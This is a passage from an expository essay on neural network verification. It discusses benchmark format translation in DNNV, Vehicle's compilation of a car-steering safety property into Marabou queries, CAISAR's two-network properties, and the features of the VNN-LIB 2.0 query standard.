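### What counts of benchmarks can show

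*DNNV* has the best figures on how much formats mattered. Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks that developers had used to test 13 verifiers, and checked which verifiers could run which benchmarks. They excluded the combinations that activation functions made impossible, which left 223. The verifiers could run 68 of these (30%) without translation, and 166 (74%) after the DNNV tool translated the networks and properties. Planet went from 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13.

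So most of the failures had nothing to do with what the algorithms could decide. But these figures don't measure unmet demand for richer specifications. *DNNV* also rewrites networks, for instance by merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it, and many of the benchmarks it made usable were ordinary robustness benchmarks. Researchers who couldn't run those benchmarks were only missing a comparison with other tools.

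An appendix to *DNNV* describes the properties in these benchmarks, which makes it a small survey of published specifications. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

| Collection | Share that only concerns local robustness or a constant label, by benchmark | The same share, by property or query |
|---|---|---|
| *DNNV*, 2021 | At least 11 of 19 (58%) | At least 95% of 29,580 |
| Main track of VNN-COMP, 2026 | 9 of 24 (38%) | 62% of 3,373 |

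A script can generate robustness properties from labelled images, one at a time, whereas writing the ten ACAS Xu properties required an understanding of collision avoidance. Two of the benchmarks in *DNNV* contain 10,000 robustness properties each, which together make up about two thirds of the total. Counting properties therefore makes robustness look more dominant than it is, and counting benchmarks is probably fairer.

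The two rows don't show a trend, because researchers collected the benchmarks in different ways. The 2021 set also comes from papers that introduced verifiers, so it shows how developers tested their tools, not what people outside the field wanted to know. Some uses also never become public. Alberti and colleagues mention that companies have used CAISAR on cases they can't publish, which might involve richer specifications than the public benchmarks or just more robustness properties.

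### From a car on a road to two queries

Specification languages better show what people might ask if the query format didn't limit them. In a worked example from *Vehicle*, the claim is that a car driving along a straight road never leaves it while a cross-wind pushes the car sideways. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line. At each step, a network with more than 20,000 nodes receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position and outputs a change in its sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and each reading is off by at most 0.25.

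This covers any number of steps, so no single query can express it. A proof by induction reduces it to a condition on one run of the network. Call the current reading s, the previous reading r and the network's output N(s, r). The condition is that

−1.25 < N(s, r) + 2s − r < 1.25

whenever s and r both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

An ideal controller would output r − 2s. With perfect readings, the car's new velocity would cancel both its current distance from the centre line and the current wind, so its next position would equal the next change in wind speed, which is at most 1. Sensor errors can add 0.5 through the term 2s and 0.25 through r, and the network's departure from the ideal adds less than 1.25. The car therefore stays less than 3 from the centre line, which keeps it on the road. Its next reading is within 3.25, so the same argument applies to the next step.

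The Vehicle compiler turns the condition into queries in five steps:

1. It negates the specification, because the verifier searches for a counterexample. The query now asks for some s and r within their limits for which the double inequality fails.
2. It pushes the "not" inwards. The double inequality is an "and", so its negation is an "or": N(s, r) + 2s − r ≤ −1.25, or N(s, r) + 2s − r ≥ 1.25.
3. It moves the "or" to the outside, which gives two alternatives, each with its own copy of the limits on s and r.
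4. It replaces s, r and N(s, r) with the names that the query format uses for the network's inputs and output, here x0, x1 and y0.
5. It writes each alternative to a separate file. The first contains the limits on x0 and x1 and the line y0 + 2x0 − x1 ≤ −1.25.

Marabou refuted both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The rest of the argument is a proof in Agda, a proof assistant. The proof uses Marabou's result, so it doesn't need to represent the network.

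Vehicle doesn't pass the "or" to the verifier because, according to its current documentation, *Verifying a specification*, verifiers often lack support for disjunction. Vehicle therefore didn't need Marabou to handle disjunctions, even though Wu and colleagues praise Marabou's "richer and more flexible" syntax. *Vehicle* reports that the developers chose Marabou because the last line of each query relates the output to the inputs, and they believed that tools based on abstract interpretation or interval arithmetic couldn't solve such inequalities.

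They were accurate about how those tools were presented, but less accurate about what the algorithms could do. The LinearizeNN benchmark in the 2026 competition has specifications of this form, and nine tools solved every instance once its creators had passed the inputs through to the output layer. In 2022, the tools' manuals gave users no reason to expect this.

### What splitting costs the user

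Vehicle's documentation warns that "if" statements, "and" inside a "for every", and "or" inside a "there exists" increase the number of queries. More queries take longer to verify, so users have a reason to keep their specifications simple. In the published examples, the effect is small. Daggitt and colleagues report that a newer version of the compiler turns the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

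The compiler evidently misses a shortcut for property 8, which allows either of two advisories. With one network per property, the hand count in the table of ACAS Xu properties is 29 queries, three of them for property 8. A literal translation of property 8 takes sixteen queries instead of three, which brings the total to 42, exactly the compiler's number. For these networks, the compiler therefore produces 13 unnecessary queries.

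Needless copies of the network are a more serious problem. The specification "there is an input a with f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" uses the network f twice. A naive translation would give the verifier two copies of f, and the time to solve a query can grow exponentially with the number of copies. The compiler therefore looks for uses of f whose inputs must be equal and merges them. It has to do this late, because two inputs with different names may be equal only because of other constraints.

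The newer compiler also lets users state the aircraft properties in real-world units, such as radians and metres per second, and include the conversion to the network's scaled inputs in the specification. A user who wrote the scaled numbers by hand could easily make a mistake that no verifier would detect.

### When the format was the obstacle

Specifications about two networks are the best evidence that interfaces discouraged richer specifications. *Vehicle* gives the example of a small "student" network that should stay within ε of the larger "teacher" it learned from. Marabou's engine could have handled the query, but in 2022 its query files had no way to name the variables of a second network. Vehicle's developers proposed an extension to the query language and made their compiler output the extended format before Marabou could read it.

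CAISAR supports the same kind of specification in a different way. One of its examples has two networks with five inputs each, all between 0 and 1, and requires their first outputs to differ by at most 0.125. Alberti and colleagues state that such properties can't be expressed in the specification languages of existing tools, including the competition's winners. CAISAR combines the two networks into one that also computes the difference, then sends an ordinary query to those same tools, unmodified. It can do this for nine verifiers. The tools could already check such properties, but only for users who knew how to combine the networks themselves.

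The people who make this case are not neutral. The developers of CAISAR and Vehicle have spent years building richer languages, and Cordeiro's co-authors include people from both projects and from Marabou, as well as organisers of the competition. Their account of what the format can't express is easy to check and mostly correct, although Alberti and colleagues say that VNN-LIB restricts specifications to conjunctions, while the competition's rules allow "or". Their claim that users need more is harder to assess, because they support it mainly with their own examples. A list of users who had tried and failed to pose such queries would make it more convincing.

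### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 2.0 of the shared format, VNN-LIB, removes many of these obstacles. Daggitt (2025) announced it on December 14, 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, hoping it would make solvers more expressive. Daggitt also announced free parsing libraries and a plan to send students to help upgrade existing tools.

The small classifier from the first section shows the difference. The specification "raising x₁ and leaving x₂ alone never lowers A" previously required a merged network. In version 2.0 the query looks like this, apart from a line with the version number and the limits on the inputs:

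```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [3]))
(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

In a declaration, the number in square brackets gives the size of the input or output. Elsewhere it picks out an element, counting from zero, so Y[0] is score A in the first run and V[0] is score A in the second.

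The line `(equal-to f)` means that both declarations refer to the same network file. A verifier may then reuse a fact it has proved about one copy, for instance that h₁ is never negative throughout the box before its ReLU is applied. A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect such sharing to make verification much faster.

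Hidden neurons get names too. For "whenever h₂ is 0, C beats B", the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [3] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(assert (== H[1] 0.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[2]))
```

Here "relu_out" is the name that the network file gives to the outputs of the hidden layer.

The word `real` in these examples is a numeric type. Networks normally run on floating-point numbers, which round every result, but many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network. Version 2.0 requires users to choose a numeric type in the query. If they choose a type such as `float32`, the verifier must account for rounding. If they choose `real`, they explicitly accept that rounding may make the result wrong. This makes the meaning of the answer more precise, but doesn't let users ask about anything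 new.

Roy and colleagues state that version 2.0 of the standard has the same logical connectives as version 1.0, including "and" and "or". It still has no "not", which users can avoid needing by reversing comparisons, and no alternating quantifiers. The designers consulted the verification community at length and, as a result, added support for several networks, hidden neurons, multiple inputs and outputs, and types. If many people had felt limited by the format's Boolean structure, they could have said so then. Since they already had "or", this is evidence that the existing support was sufficient, not that nobody used it.

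Tools need not support the whole standard. For example, a tool can report that it accepts only single networks and reject any query with two. Roy and colleagues allowed this so that developers could switch to the new format without first implementing all its features. This is a sensible way to get a standard adopted, but a user with an unusual specification may still find few tools that accept it.

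Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used version 2.0, and that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT were among the tools that answered queries written in it. The 200 queries that required it made up about 6% of the total, counting those in the main track. That share is small, but the deadline for new benchmarks came less than five months after the standard's release, so it is too early to conclude much from these numbers. Benchmarks from people who have no verifier or specification language of their own to promote would be better evidence of demand.
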